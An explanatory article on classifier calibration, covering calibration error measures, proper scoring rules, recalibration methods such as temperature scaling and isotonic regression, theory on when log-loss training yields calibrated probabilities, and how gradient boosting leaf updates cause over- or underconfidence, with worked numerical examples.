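# Are Well-Regularised Gradient Boosting and Neural Networks Already Calibrated, and When Does Recalibration Make Their Predictions Worse?

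## What does it mean for a classifier to be calibrated, and what does recalibration change?

A probabilistic classifier takes a case, such as a patient's test results or the text of an email, and returns a probability for each class it might belong to. The classifier is calibrated when those probabilities match how often each class actually occurs. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients an 80% risk of disease. The model is calibrated at that level if about eighty of them have the disease, and overconfident if only sixty do, because its probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies warrant. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the size of a probability and not just on the ranking of cases. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) point out in *Beta calibration* that the user of a well-calibrated classifier can derive the threshold for acting directly from the costs of the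 possible mistakes.

Many trained models are not calibrated, and the usual remedy is recalibration, also called post-hoc calibration. This involves fitting a function to the outputs of the trained model (the base model) and using it to correct each predicted probability. The benefit is in doubt particularly for gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and for neural networks. Developers usually regularise both, which means limiting how closely the model fits its training data. A well-regularised model may already be calibrated, in which case recalibration can make its predictions worse.

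### Two classes and several

Let Y be 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and let f(X) be the probability of a positive outcome that the model f gives to a case with features X. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it predicts,

P(Y = 1 given f(X) = p) = p.

Calibration is an average over all the cases that share a prediction, so it can hold even when the prediction is far from the true risk for each case. If a model gives five patients a 60% chance of falling ill, and three are certain to fall ill and two are certain not to, the model is calibrated on these five even though it doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

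A model can be overconfident in some of its predictions and underconfident in others. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes one that predicts 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5, which is overconfident, and 0.9 where it is 0.99, which is underconfident. Moving all its predictions towards 50%, or all of them away from it, could not fix both errors.

With more than two classes, a model returns a probability for each class, and "calibrated" can refer to stronger or weaker conditions. Full calibration requires that, among cases given the same list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as its probability. Top-class calibration requires only that, among cases with the same highest probability, the predicted class is correct that often. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the classes occur in 60%, 10% and 30% of those cases, its predictions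 meet the top-class condition but not the full one. Much of the work on neural networks uses the top-class condition, including *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made the miscalibration of deep networks widely known.

Even with two classes, a model can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of the positive class for half the cases, of which 20% are positive, and a 90% chance for the other half, all of which are positive. It underestimates the positive class by ten points in both halves. But its confidence in its predicted class is always 90%, which matches its average accuracy (80% on the first half and 100% on the second), so a check of the top class alone would find no miscalibration.

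### Twenty forecasts by hand

The measures are easiest to see on a small example. A model makes twenty forecasts, using only three different probabilities.

| Predicted probability | Cases | Positives | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors | Sum of log losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.70 | 5.45 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 3.37 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.72 |
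| All | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 3.75 | 11.54 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the predicted probability. Here the points are (0.1, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8). A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In this example, the middle point is on the diagonal, the left one is above it and the right one is below it, which is the pattern of an overconfident model. Real models rarely repeat a prediction exactly, so analysts sort the predictions into bins and plot one point per bin. *Probability calibration*, from the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes this procedure.

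The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each point weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = (10/20) × 0.1 + (5/20) × 0 + (5/20) × 0.1 = 0.075.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and its outcome, with no grouping of forecasts. A positive case with a forecast of 0.1 adds (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 to the total, and a negative case with the same forecast adds 0.01. The total over the twenty cases is 3.75, so the Brier score is 3.75/20 = 0.1875. Log loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same two cases add 2.30 and 0.11, and the average over all twenty is 0.577. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. As the probability given to the actual outcome goes to zero, the squared error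 for that case goes to 1 and the log loss goes to infinity.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the lowest expected loss by stating it. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it vanishes at p = q.

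### Calibration error and refinement error

The same line of algebra splits the loss of a whole model. Let c(p) be the true frequency of positives among the cases that receive the prediction p. Averaging over all cases gives

expected Brier score = average of (p − c(p))² + average of c(p)(1 − c(p)).

The left-hand average is the calibration error, which measures how far the predictions lie from the frequencies. The right-hand average is the refinement error, the uncertainty that would remain if every prediction equalled its frequency. It is small when the model sorts cases into groups that are nearly all positive or nearly all negative. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, which holds for every proper scoring rule. For log loss, the squared distance becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution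 lies from another) and c(1 − c) becomes the entropy. The paper's Brier score sums over both classes, so its values are twice the ones here.

If the twenty cases stand for the whole population, the example's calibration error is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0075. Its refinement error is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.18. They add up to the earlier Brier score of 0.1875. So only 4% of this model's loss comes from miscalibration, even though its 10% forecasts are wrong by a factor of two.

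Other forecasts for the same twenty cases show what each part responds to.

| Forecasts | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.0075 | 0.1800 | 0.1875 | 0.577 |
| Each group's own frequency: 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1800 | 0.1800 | 0.544 |
| Upper two groups merged: 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1850 | 0.1850 | 0.556 |
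| Base rate for everyone: 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.688 |

The last row shows the usual reason not to treat calibration as a goal in itself. Nine of the twenty cases are positive, so a forecast of 45% for every case is perfectly calibrated. But it can't distinguish one case from another, and it is much worse than the miscalibrated original on both proper scores.

No recalibration can do better than the row that uses each group's own frequency. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues prove the general result that replacing each prediction p with c(p) gives the lowest expected loss of any function of the predictions. This replacement removes all of the calibration error and leaves only the refinement error.

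Recalibration can never lower refinement error, because a recalibration function receives only the base model's prediction. If two patients both have a prediction of 60%, it must give both the same new value, even if their records differ. More formally, suppose we apply a recalibration function g and then the best possible further correction h. The combination is still a function of the original predictions, so it cannot do better than the best such function. If g sends two different predictions to the same value, as in the merged row, no later step can separate them, and the refinement error rises (here from 0.18 to 0.185). If g is one-to-one, a later step can undo it, so the refinement error stays the same.

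### How recalibration works in practice

The true frequencies c(p) are unknown, so a practitioner has to estimate the correction from data. The usual procedure is to train the base model, freeze it, and run it on a calibration set of labelled cases it did not train on. The practitioner then fits a function from the model's outputs to the labels and applies it to every later prediction.

The calibration set has to be separate from the training set because a model performs better on its training data than on new data. A function fitted to training predictions would overstate how reliable the model is and, according to scikit-learn's documentation, push probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Holding cases out leaves less data for training, and cross-validation is the common way to avoid this. Scikit-learn splits the data into several parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the others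 and predicts the part left out. It can then fit one correction per copy and average the corrected copies, or fit a single correction to the pooled held-out predictions and apply it to a model trained on all the data.

Calibration sets tend to be small, so most methods fit a function from a narrow family. The table lists the six methods relevant to the later evidence. In it, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), back into a probability.

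| Method | New probability for a prediction p | Fitted parameters | Can it leave every p unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on probabilities | σ(αp + β) | 2 | No |
| Platt scaling on logits | σ(α·logit(p) + β) | 2 | Yes, at α = 1, β = 0 |
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(p)/T) | 1 | Yes, at T = 1 |
| Beta calibration | σ(a·log p − b·log(1 − p) + c) | 3 | Yes, at a = b = 1, c = 0 |
| Isotonic regression | m(p), the best-fitting non-decreasing step function | No fixed number | Only approximately, in steps |
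| Venn-Abers prediction | p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), from two isotonic fits | No fixed number | Only approximately |

John Platt designed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose outputs are distances from a boundary rather than probabilities. An S-shaped curve is a natural way to map those distances to values between 0 and 1. The name "Platt scaling" now covers two different procedures. Applied to logits, the curve can stretch, shrink or shift the model's log-odds, or leave them unchanged. Applied to probabilities, it puts them through an S-shaped curve a second time. No choice of α and β then leaves every probability unchanged, so the method must distort a model that was already calibrated. Kull and colleagues stressed this point, and *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) repeats it.

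Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks, keeps only the stretching and shrinking. T above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 50%, and T below 1 pushes them outwards. In the worked example the value that minimises log loss is about T = 1.57. It turns the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% into about 20%, 56% and 80%, and the Brier score falls from 0.1875 to 0.1803. Nearly all the calibration error is gone. The 60% forecast, which was correct, has moved slightly the wrong way, because a single parameter cannot fix the ends and spare the middle. (This fit uses the same cases for fitting and for judging, which flatters it; a real one must not.)

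Beta calibration includes both of the logit-based methods as special cases. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on logits, and fixing c = 0 as well gives temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. The third parameter lets the correction differ between low and high probabilities. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to zero, so a alone sets how strongly the new logit responds to the old one; when p is near 1, b does. The plot of new logits against old ones is therefore roughly two straight pieces that meet at p = 0.5, according to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022). Beta calibration needs no special software because it can be fitted as a logistic regression with log p and log(1 − p) as the two inputs. However, it can only produce a fixed set of shapes. If a model's errors follow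 a more complicated curve, the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) suggests that a method without a preset formula may do better.

Isotonic regression is such a method. It assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower corrected probability, and among all functions with that property it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The algorithm sorts the cases by prediction, merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order, gives each merged group its joint frequency, and repeats until the frequencies never decrease. In the worked example the frequencies 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 already rise, so isotonic regression would leave them unchanged. Merging groups removes the differences between their predictions, which can increase refinement error. The three parametric formulas on logits or log-probabilities do not have this problem as long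 as their slopes are positive, and neither does Platt scaling on probabilities.

Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, adding the case to the calibration set once with the label 0 and once with the label 1. The two fits give a lower value p₀ and an upper value p₁, and their difference shows how much one extra label can change the prediction. Suppose a new case in the example receives a prediction of 0.9. With the label 0, its group has four positives out of six, so p₀ = 0.667. With the label 1, it has five, so p₁ = 0.833. Venn-Abers combines the two values into 0.714, which is closer to 0.5 than the 0.8 from plain isotonic regression.

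For several classes, temperature scaling divides all the model's logits by one shared T, which never changes which class ranks highest. Extending most two-class methods takes more steps. The practitioner fits one function per class, treating that class as positive and all others as negative, then rescales the results to sum to one.

### How to tell whether a recalibration helped

Comparing ECE before and after recalibration is a poor way to check whether recalibration helped, mainly because ECE does not measure refinement. A function that replaces every prediction with the base rate can reach zero ECE while discarding all the information in the model's predictions.

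Real methods do a milder version of this. In 2017, Guo and colleagues applied histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, to a DenseNet-161 image classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. ECE, the measure most papers of the time put first, improved from 6.28% to 4.52%, but log loss rose from 0.93 to 1.47 and the error rate rose from 22.6% to 48.3%. In the much newer *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found a similar effect across 832 pairings of a model with a two-class tabular dataset. Binning into equal-sized groups reduced ECE more than any other method but ranked last on the Brier score, behind the base models without recalibration.

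ECE is also hard to estimate. Its value depends on the bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a wide bin. If all twenty forecasts in the example go into a single bin, the average prediction is 0.425 and the observed frequency is 0.45, so ECE drops from 0.075 to 0.025 with the same forecasts. Narrow bins hold fewer cases, so they can show gaps by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20% to ten cases, the observed frequency will miss 20% by almost ten points on average, which is about as large as the gap in the example's lowest bin. An ECE above zero therefore doesn't prove miscalibration, and a small drop is weak evidence of improvement.

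A better yardstick is the change in a proper scoring rule on test data that played no part in fitting either the model or the correction:

improvement = test loss of the base model − test loss after recalibration.

When the same model is scored before and after recalibration, any fall in expected loss has to come from lower calibration error, because recalibration cannot reduce refinement error. Any refinement it destroys raises the loss. Comparisons between two different models are harder to interpret. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration, because a worse-calibrated model can still score better by separating the classes much better. In the merged row of the example, which shows one model before and after recalibration, calibration error falls by 0.0075 and refinement error rises by 0.005, so the Brier score falls by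 0.0025.

The measure is a net figure, so a result near zero could mean that the function changed nothing or that its improvements and harms cancelled out. It is also noisy on a small test set. The choice between log loss and the Brier score matters because isotonic regression can output exactly 0 or 1, and one wrong case at such a value makes the log loss infinite. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by the Brier score and report log loss alongside it. Log loss is still worth watching where confident errors have serious consequences, since the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01% when the event happens.

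For any given model, we need to find out whether it is calibrated and whether the function fitted to its predictions lowers its loss on new cases. If the model is calibrated, no function of its predictions can reduce its expected loss under a proper scoring rule, so recalibration can at best recover the identity map. If the model is not calibrated, recalibration could lower or raise the loss, because the fitted function is estimated from a limited calibration set. It lowers the loss only if the miscalibration it removes is larger than the error it adds.

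## Why would training on log loss give calibrated probabilities?

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that gives every case its true probability has the lowest expected loss, and such a model is calibrated. But training searches only the functions that a given kind of model can express, and these rarely include the true probabilities. The function with the lowest expected loss in a restricted family may not be calibrated, even if others in the family are. Many practitioners nonetheless conclude that training on log loss is enough to produce calibrated probabilities. The scikit-learn user guide once said that logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises log loss, a claim that *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) quotes and refutes.

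### Logistic regression on two overlapping classes

Their counterexample has a single feature, x. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally dense, so the true probability of a positive is 50%. Every case below −1 is negative and every case above 1 is positive.

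Logistic regression predicts σ(wx + b). By symmetry the best b is 0, and log loss is lowest at about w = 1.45.

| Range of x | Share of cases | True probability | Logistic regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 1/4 | 0% | 1% to 19% |
| −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 1 to 3 | 1/4 | 100% | 81% to 99% |

Each prediction corresponds to exactly one value of x, so the fraction of positives among cases given that prediction is the true probability at that x. Half of the cases given 75% are positive, and all of the cases given 85% are. The ECE is about 0.12 even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

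The family also contains a perfectly calibrated model, the constant prediction of 50% (w = 0). But its log loss is 0.693, against 0.424 for the fitted curve, so minimising log loss doesn't select it. The true probabilities would have a log loss of 0.347, but they form a staircase, which the smooth curve can't match for any choice of w and b.

### The balance property

Logistic regression does guarantee something weaker. The derivative of a case's log loss with respect to its logit is f(x) − y, the prediction minus the outcome. An unpenalised fit stops where the total derivative is zero for the intercept and for each coefficient:

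sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) = 0, and sum of xᵢⱼ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) = 0 for every feature j.

The equation for the intercept makes the average prediction equal the base rate on the training data. Actuaries call this the balance property and value it because it sets the overall price level correctly. In *The Balance Property*, Wüthrich (2026) credits the general result to Nelder and Wedderburn. It holds for generalised linear models (regressions that pass a weighted sum of features through a fixed curve) when the curve is the "canonical" one for the loss. For log loss, the weighted sum must be the logit of the predicted probability. Other curves put unequal weights on the errors in these equations, so the unweighted sum of the errors is generally not zero.

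When a feature marks membership of a category, its equation also gives balance within that category. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) illustrates this with models of the cost of workers' compensation claims. A Poisson regression, which used the canonical curve, had zero average error on the training data, overall and for each sex. Gradient-boosted trees trained with a non-canonical combination underpredicted the average claim of about 13,000 by about 2,100. But after a single multiplicative factor removed that shortfall, the boosted trees looked better calibrated on test data than the Poisson model.

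Balance is a much weaker property than calibration. Gatti (2026) points out in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* that a calibrated model's predictions must match the outcomes on average within every range of predictions. Balance requires this only over the full range from 0 to 1. The logistic regression on the overlapping classes satisfies both equations exactly. Its average prediction equals the base rate of 50% because errors on one side of zero cancel those on the other, but its predictions still miss the true frequencies by twelve points on average.

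The current scikit-learn guide is more careful than the old one. It describes logistic regression as "more likely" to be calibrated, and attributes the good result in its example to data that follow a linear mechanism and a penalty that is neither too strong nor too weak. It also limits the balance property to the unpenalised case. With a penalty on the coefficients, the equations for the features no longer hold, although the equation for the intercept still does if the intercept isn't penalised.

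### Calibration means that no function of the output lowers the loss

Błasiok and colleagues replace the requirement of reaching the global minimum with one that a restricted model might meet. They start from a simple claim about strictly proper scoring rules, for which the true probability is the only minimiser. A model f is perfectly calibrated exactly when, for every function κ,

expected loss of f(X) ≤ expected loss of κ(f(X)).

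The proof uses the fact, from the first section, that the best function of a model's predictions replaces each prediction v with its true frequency c(v). If the model is calibrated, this replacement changes nothing, so no κ can improve on the original predictions. If the model is miscalibrated, the replacement changes the predictions for a positive share of cases and lowers their expected loss, so the inequality fails.

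In the overlapping-classes example, the recalibration function maps predictions below 19% to 0%, those between 19% and 81% to 50%, and those above 81% to 100%. This reduces the log loss from 0.424 to 0.347.

The condition compares a model only with altered versions of itself, so a model can satisfy it even when its predictions are far from the true probabilities. A model that always predicts the base rate is one example.

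### An approximate version

No trained model will satisfy the claim exactly, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with error bounds. They allow only gentle corrections, which move a prediction v to v + η(v). The shift η has to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the shifts for two predictions can differ by no more than the predictions themselves do. The post-processing gap (pGap) is the largest reduction in expected Brier score that such a correction can achieve:

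pGap = expected Brier score of f − lowest expected Brier score after a gentle correction.

The smooth calibration error (smCE) measures miscalibration directly:

smCE = largest possible average of (y − f(x)) · η(f(x)),

where η is again 1-Lipschitz and takes values between −1 and 1. Here η works as a set of weights. The average is large if outcomes run consistently above the predictions in one range, or below them in another, and smoothly varying weights can pick out those ranges. The smooth calibration error is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model, and otherwise it roughly tracks how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated.

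The theorem connects the two:

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 · smCE.

Both halves follow from expanding a square. Shifting the predictions by η lowers the expected Brier score by

2 · average of (y − f)η − average of η².

The first term is at most 2 · smCE and the second only subtracts, which proves the right-hand inequality. For the left-hand one, take the η that attains the smooth calibration error, call that error s, and shift the predictions by s · η instead. The improvement is then 2s² minus at most s², so it is at least s². (If a shifted prediction leaves the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the boundary can only help.)

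The twenty forecasts from the first section illustrate the theorem. Their predictions of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 need shifts of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, which are gradual enough to be allowed, so the gap equals the full calibration error, 0.0075. The best weights are 1 at the lowest prediction and 0.2 at the highest, which gives a smooth calibration error of 0.045. The theorem therefore gives 0.002 ≤ 0.0075 ≤ 0.09.

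The result is mainly useful for bounding calibration error using loss. If no gentle correction can lower a model's Brier score by more than 0.0004, its smooth calibration error is at most √0.0004 = 0.02. This bound can't be improved in general, because a model that predicts 52% for everyone when half the cases are positive meets it exactly. The best correction lowers that model's Brier score by 0.0004, and its smooth calibration error is 0.02. Because of the square root, a bound ten times smaller requires the largest possible reduction in Brier score to be a hundred times smaller.

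A model can have a small smooth calibration error and a large ECE. Suppose it gives 48% to cases that are all negative and 52% to cases that are all positive, in equal numbers. The ECE is 0.48, but the smooth calibration error is only 0.0096, because moving every prediction two percentage points to 50% would make the model calibrated. The theorem therefore gives little information about corrections that change abruptly between nearby predictions. In this example, a step function could reduce the Brier score from 0.23 to zero, but the best gentle correction reduces it by only 0.019.

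For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues apply the corrections to the logits, with shifts of at most 4. They prove that 2 · smCE² ≤ gap, so if the gap is 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most about 0.014. They also need to use logits to bound the gap from above. Suppose a model predicts probabilities very close to 0 and 1 where the true probabilities are 10% and 90%. As its predictions approach 0 and 1, its smooth calibration error stays near 0.05, but the log loss that correcting the probabilities directly could save grows without limit.

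### Which models can make the correction themselves

Suppose that recalibrating any model in a family always gives another model in the same family. Then the model with the lowest log loss in the family must be calibrated, because otherwise recalibrating it would give a model in the family with an even lower loss. Whether training on log loss gives calibrated probabilities therefore depends largely on whether the kind of model being trained can represent corrections to its own output.

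A single decision tree can represent any correction to its own output. It sorts cases into leaves and gives each leaf one probability, so applying κ changes only those probabilities and keeps the same splits. If a leaf predicts 70% and 60% of its cases are positive, changing its prediction to 60% lowers the loss. On the overlapping classes, a tree with splits at −1 and 1 recovers the true probabilities exactly.

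Training a logistic regression can already make any correction that scales or shifts its logits, but not a nonlinear one. Platt scaling on logits and temperature scaling only scale and shift, so they would leave the model fitted to the overlapping classes unchanged, despite its ECE of 0.12. Isotonic regression could fix the model's calibration, because the correct mapping is a step function that never decreases.

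Gradient boosting produces sums of trees, which lie somewhere in between. Relabelling the leaves of one tree changes only that tree's contribution, but the correction the total needs may depend on all the trees at once. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features in four equally common combinations, and the true probability is 90% when both are "yes" and 10% otherwise. Trees with a single split can only add a separate contribution from each feature to the logit. At the minimum of log loss, their sum predicts about 1% when neither feature is "yes", 19% when one is and 81% when both are. All three predictions are miscalibrated, and adding more one-split trees doesn't help. Trees with two levels of splits can fix this because they can represent the four combinations separately.

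For deep networks the argument is only partly proved. Extra layers can compute a gentle correction of the logit, so a sufficiently deep family is at least approximately able to absorb one. Whether training finds the correction is another matter. Błasiok and colleagues offer three reasons to expect it:

- If adding a layer would noticeably reduce test loss, the developers of a state-of-the-art network would probably have added it already. This is an argument about what developers do.
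- Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, may find simple corrections by itself before training ends. They call this conjecture informal and speculative.
- Training may behave as if it minimised the loss plus a penalty λ times the network's complexity. If the family can absorb gentle corrections and each raises the complexity by at most 1, they prove that the minimiser has pGap ≤ λ and so smCE ≤ √λ. The proof is short, since a correction that saved more than λ would pay for its own complexity. What remains unproved is that training real networks amounts to minimising such a sum.

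Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to many classes and to language models. They group a model's possible answers by meaning and treat the total probability of the most likely group as its confidence. If answers given with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from the favoured answer would lower the loss. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such shift would lower its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily learn. An improvement should be easy to learn only if the model can estimate the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

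This theory predicts calibration for base models (those trained only to predict text) that answer in a word or a sentence, but not necessarily for models that reason at length first or have been further trained to follow instructions. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, only the two configurations in which base models gave short answers were reliably calibrated. This fits the theory, but the experiment tests all the steps together, so it can't confirm each one.

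### From training data to new data

The argument so far concerns the expected loss over the whole population, but training minimises the loss on a finite sample. In an extreme case, a tree grown until every leaf holds a single case predicts 0 or 1 and is always right on its training data. It is perfectly calibrated there but usually very overconfident on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the image networks of 2017 were poorly calibrated for a similar reason, because they fitted small datasets almost perfectly and low training loss no longer meant low test loss.

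Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, bound the difference. With high probability, for every model in a family at once,

smCE on new data ≤ smCE on training data + complexity term + terms of order 1/√n,

where n is the number of training cases. The complexity term is the family's Rademacher complexity, multiplied by a constant and a factor of (log 2n)². Rademacher complexity measures how well the best member of the family can match labels assigned by coin flips. A family that can fit pure noise has a high value, and its calibration on the training data then guarantees nothing about new data. A small or heavily restricted family has a low value, but may be unable to reach a low error on the training data to begin with.

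Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, make this trade-off explicit for a penalty of λ times the squared size of the fitted function. Their bound for kernel regression (a smooth, flexible regression method) on a single feature contains a term √λ, which grows with the penalty, and a term proportional to 1/√(nλ), which shrinks with it. In their experiments on synthetic data, the smooth calibration error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. The bound is very loose. Even with the best λ and perfect optimisation, it is about 0.6 for 100,000 training cases, and reaching 0.04 would take more than five billion. The paper also proves that some common families, those based on the Gaussian kernel or on the Laplace kernel with more than one feature, cannot absorb gentle corrections. A weaker bound still holds for them,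 but it shrinks more slowly as n grows.

For boosted trees, Futami and Nitanda study a variant in which the ensemble's logit is a weighted average of tree outputs, and each round moves that average a little towards a new tree fitted to the current errors. If the trees are deep enough, the lowest smooth calibration error on the training data over the first T rounds is at most

constant × B²/(T + 2),

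where B is the largest value a tree can output. Doubling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the bound. On new data the complexity term adds roughly √(2ᵐ/n), apart from constants and logarithms, for trees of depth m. For a fixed depth, an error of ε then takes on the order of 1/ε rounds and 1/ε² training cases. The result needs no assumption that the classes are separable. Their parallel result for two-layer neural networks does, which excludes the overlapping classes for which intermediate probabilities matter most.

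"Deep enough" means that the depth m is at least the number of features d, so that a tree can isolate a box in the feature space by splitting on every feature. Depth can matter, as in the earlier example with two yes-or-no features, where one-split trees could not produce the necessary correction. But this requirement makes the guarantee almost useless for ordinary tabular data. With thirty features, 2ᵐ is at least a billion, and the complexity term is small only when n is far larger than that. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that the assumption is stronger than is typically necessary in practice, because shallow trees often give well-calibrated predictions. The theorem also covers only two classes, and it applies to the best round without giving a rule for finding it.

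Their experiments suggest that the depth condition comes from the method of proof. They trained boosted trees on 200 synthetic cases with two features, using trees of depth 3, which satisfy the condition, and depth 1, which do not. They also trained trees of depth 30 and depth 3 on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. The calibration measures behaved similarly whether or not the trees met the condition, and the smooth calibration error on the training data fell as boosting continued. On test data, neither this error nor the log loss kept falling. When they enlarged the synthetic training set and increased the number of boosting rounds only in proportion to the square root of its size, the test calibration error fell steadily.

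## How does gradient boosting produce probabilities, and how do they go wrong?

Gradient boosting builds trees one at a time, each correcting the summed predictions of the trees before it. The arithmetic of a single leaf shows why calibration error can keep falling on the training data after it stops falling on new cases.

### One round of boosting

The algorithm stores a logit F for each training case. Every case starts with the same F, usually 0 (a prediction of 50%) or the logit of the base rate. Each round then has four steps:

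1. Convert each logit into a probability, p = σ(F), and compute the residual y − p. A positive case with a prediction of 70% has a residual of 0.3, and a negative one has −0.7.
2. Grow a tree that groups cases with similar residuals.
3. Give each leaf the value w = Σ(y − p) / (Σp(1 − p) + λ), where the sums run over the training cases in the leaf and λ is a penalty.
4. Add η · w to the logit of every case in the leaf, where the learning rate η is a fraction such as 0.3 or 0.1.

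A new case lands in one leaf of each tree, and its prediction is

σ(starting logit + η × sum of its leaf values).

The formula in step 3 comes from Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, which describes one of the most widely used boosting libraries. If every logit in a leaf moves by w, the total log loss changes by roughly −w · Σ(y − p) + ½w² · Σp(1 − p). The penalty adds ½λw², and the sum is lowest at the value in step 3. XGBoost uses the same approximation to choose splits. Writing G for a group's total residual and H for its Σp(1 − p), the gain from splitting a group in two is

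½ · [G²/(H + λ) on the left + G²/(H + λ) on the right − G²/(H + λ) before the split] − γ,

where γ is a fixed charge for each additional leaf.

### A leaf with ten cases

Suppose a leaf holds ten training cases, of which nine are positive, but the true rate among all cases of this kind is 80%. The prediction starts at 50%, with λ = 1 and η = 0.3. The residuals add up to 9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4, and Σp(1 − p) is 2.5, so w = 4/3.5 = 1.14 and the logit rises by 0.34. If later trees keep these ten cases together, the prediction follows this path:

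| Rounds | Prediction | Log loss on the ten training cases | Expected log loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 58.5% | 0.571 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 0.441 | 0.526 |
| 6 | 79.4% | 0.366 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 85.0% | 0.336 | 0.510 |
| 20 | 89.1% | 0.326 | 0.535 |
| Limit | 90.0% | 0.325 | 0.545 |

After three rounds the model is underconfident in this leaf, and after ten it is overconfident. Its prediction passes the true rate between the sixth and seventh rounds, but nothing in the training data shows when this happens. The residuals sum to zero only when the prediction reaches 90%, so the training loss keeps falling until then.

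Another leaf with a true rate of 80% might by chance hold seven positives out of ten, and its prediction would settle at 70%. The errors in the two leaves don't cancel, because calibration compares each prediction with the true rate among the cases that receive it. The model gives 90% to one group and 70% to another when both have a true rate of 80%, so its predictions are too spread out. The search for splits adds to the problem because it favours groups with large total residuals, and some of these totals are large only by chance.

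Deeper trees can separate the nine positives from the one negative. In a leaf with only positive cases, every residual stays above zero, so the prediction keeps rising towards 100% with each round. With the same settings, the predicted probability for the nine cases reaches 96.7% after 20 rounds and about 99.6% after 100.

A single tree with very small leaves can be badly miscalibrated. In *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) grew trees of different sizes on 10,000 simulated cases and repeated this 100 times. They measured miscalibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between the predictions and a smoothed curve of observed frequencies. Trees chosen for the lowest Brier score had about 31 leaves, an ICI of 0.014 and a Brier score of 0.203. The largest trees had about 2,000 leaves,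 or five training cases per leaf. Their ICI was 0.289, and their Brier score was 0.333, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every case. A boosted ensemble moves towards certainty in small steps rather than all at once, so the developer can stop it early.

### What each control does

Several settings affect how fast the predictions change and how small the leaves can get, but few of them affect the value a given leaf's prediction would eventually converge to.

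**The learning rate and the number of rounds** work together. With η = 0.1 instead of 0.3, the leaf in the example takes about 20 rounds to reach 80% instead of between six and seven, but it follows almost the same path. Smaller steps let the developer stop closer to the best point. They also reduce each tree's influence, and Chen and Guestrin note that this leaves room for later trees to improve the model. With too few rounds, though, a small learning rate leaves predictions too close to their starting value. If 10% of cases are positive and the model starts from 50%, its average prediction is still about 24% after ten rounds with η = 0.1. Starting from the logit of the base rate avoids this error in the average, though the model can still be underconfident about individual cases.

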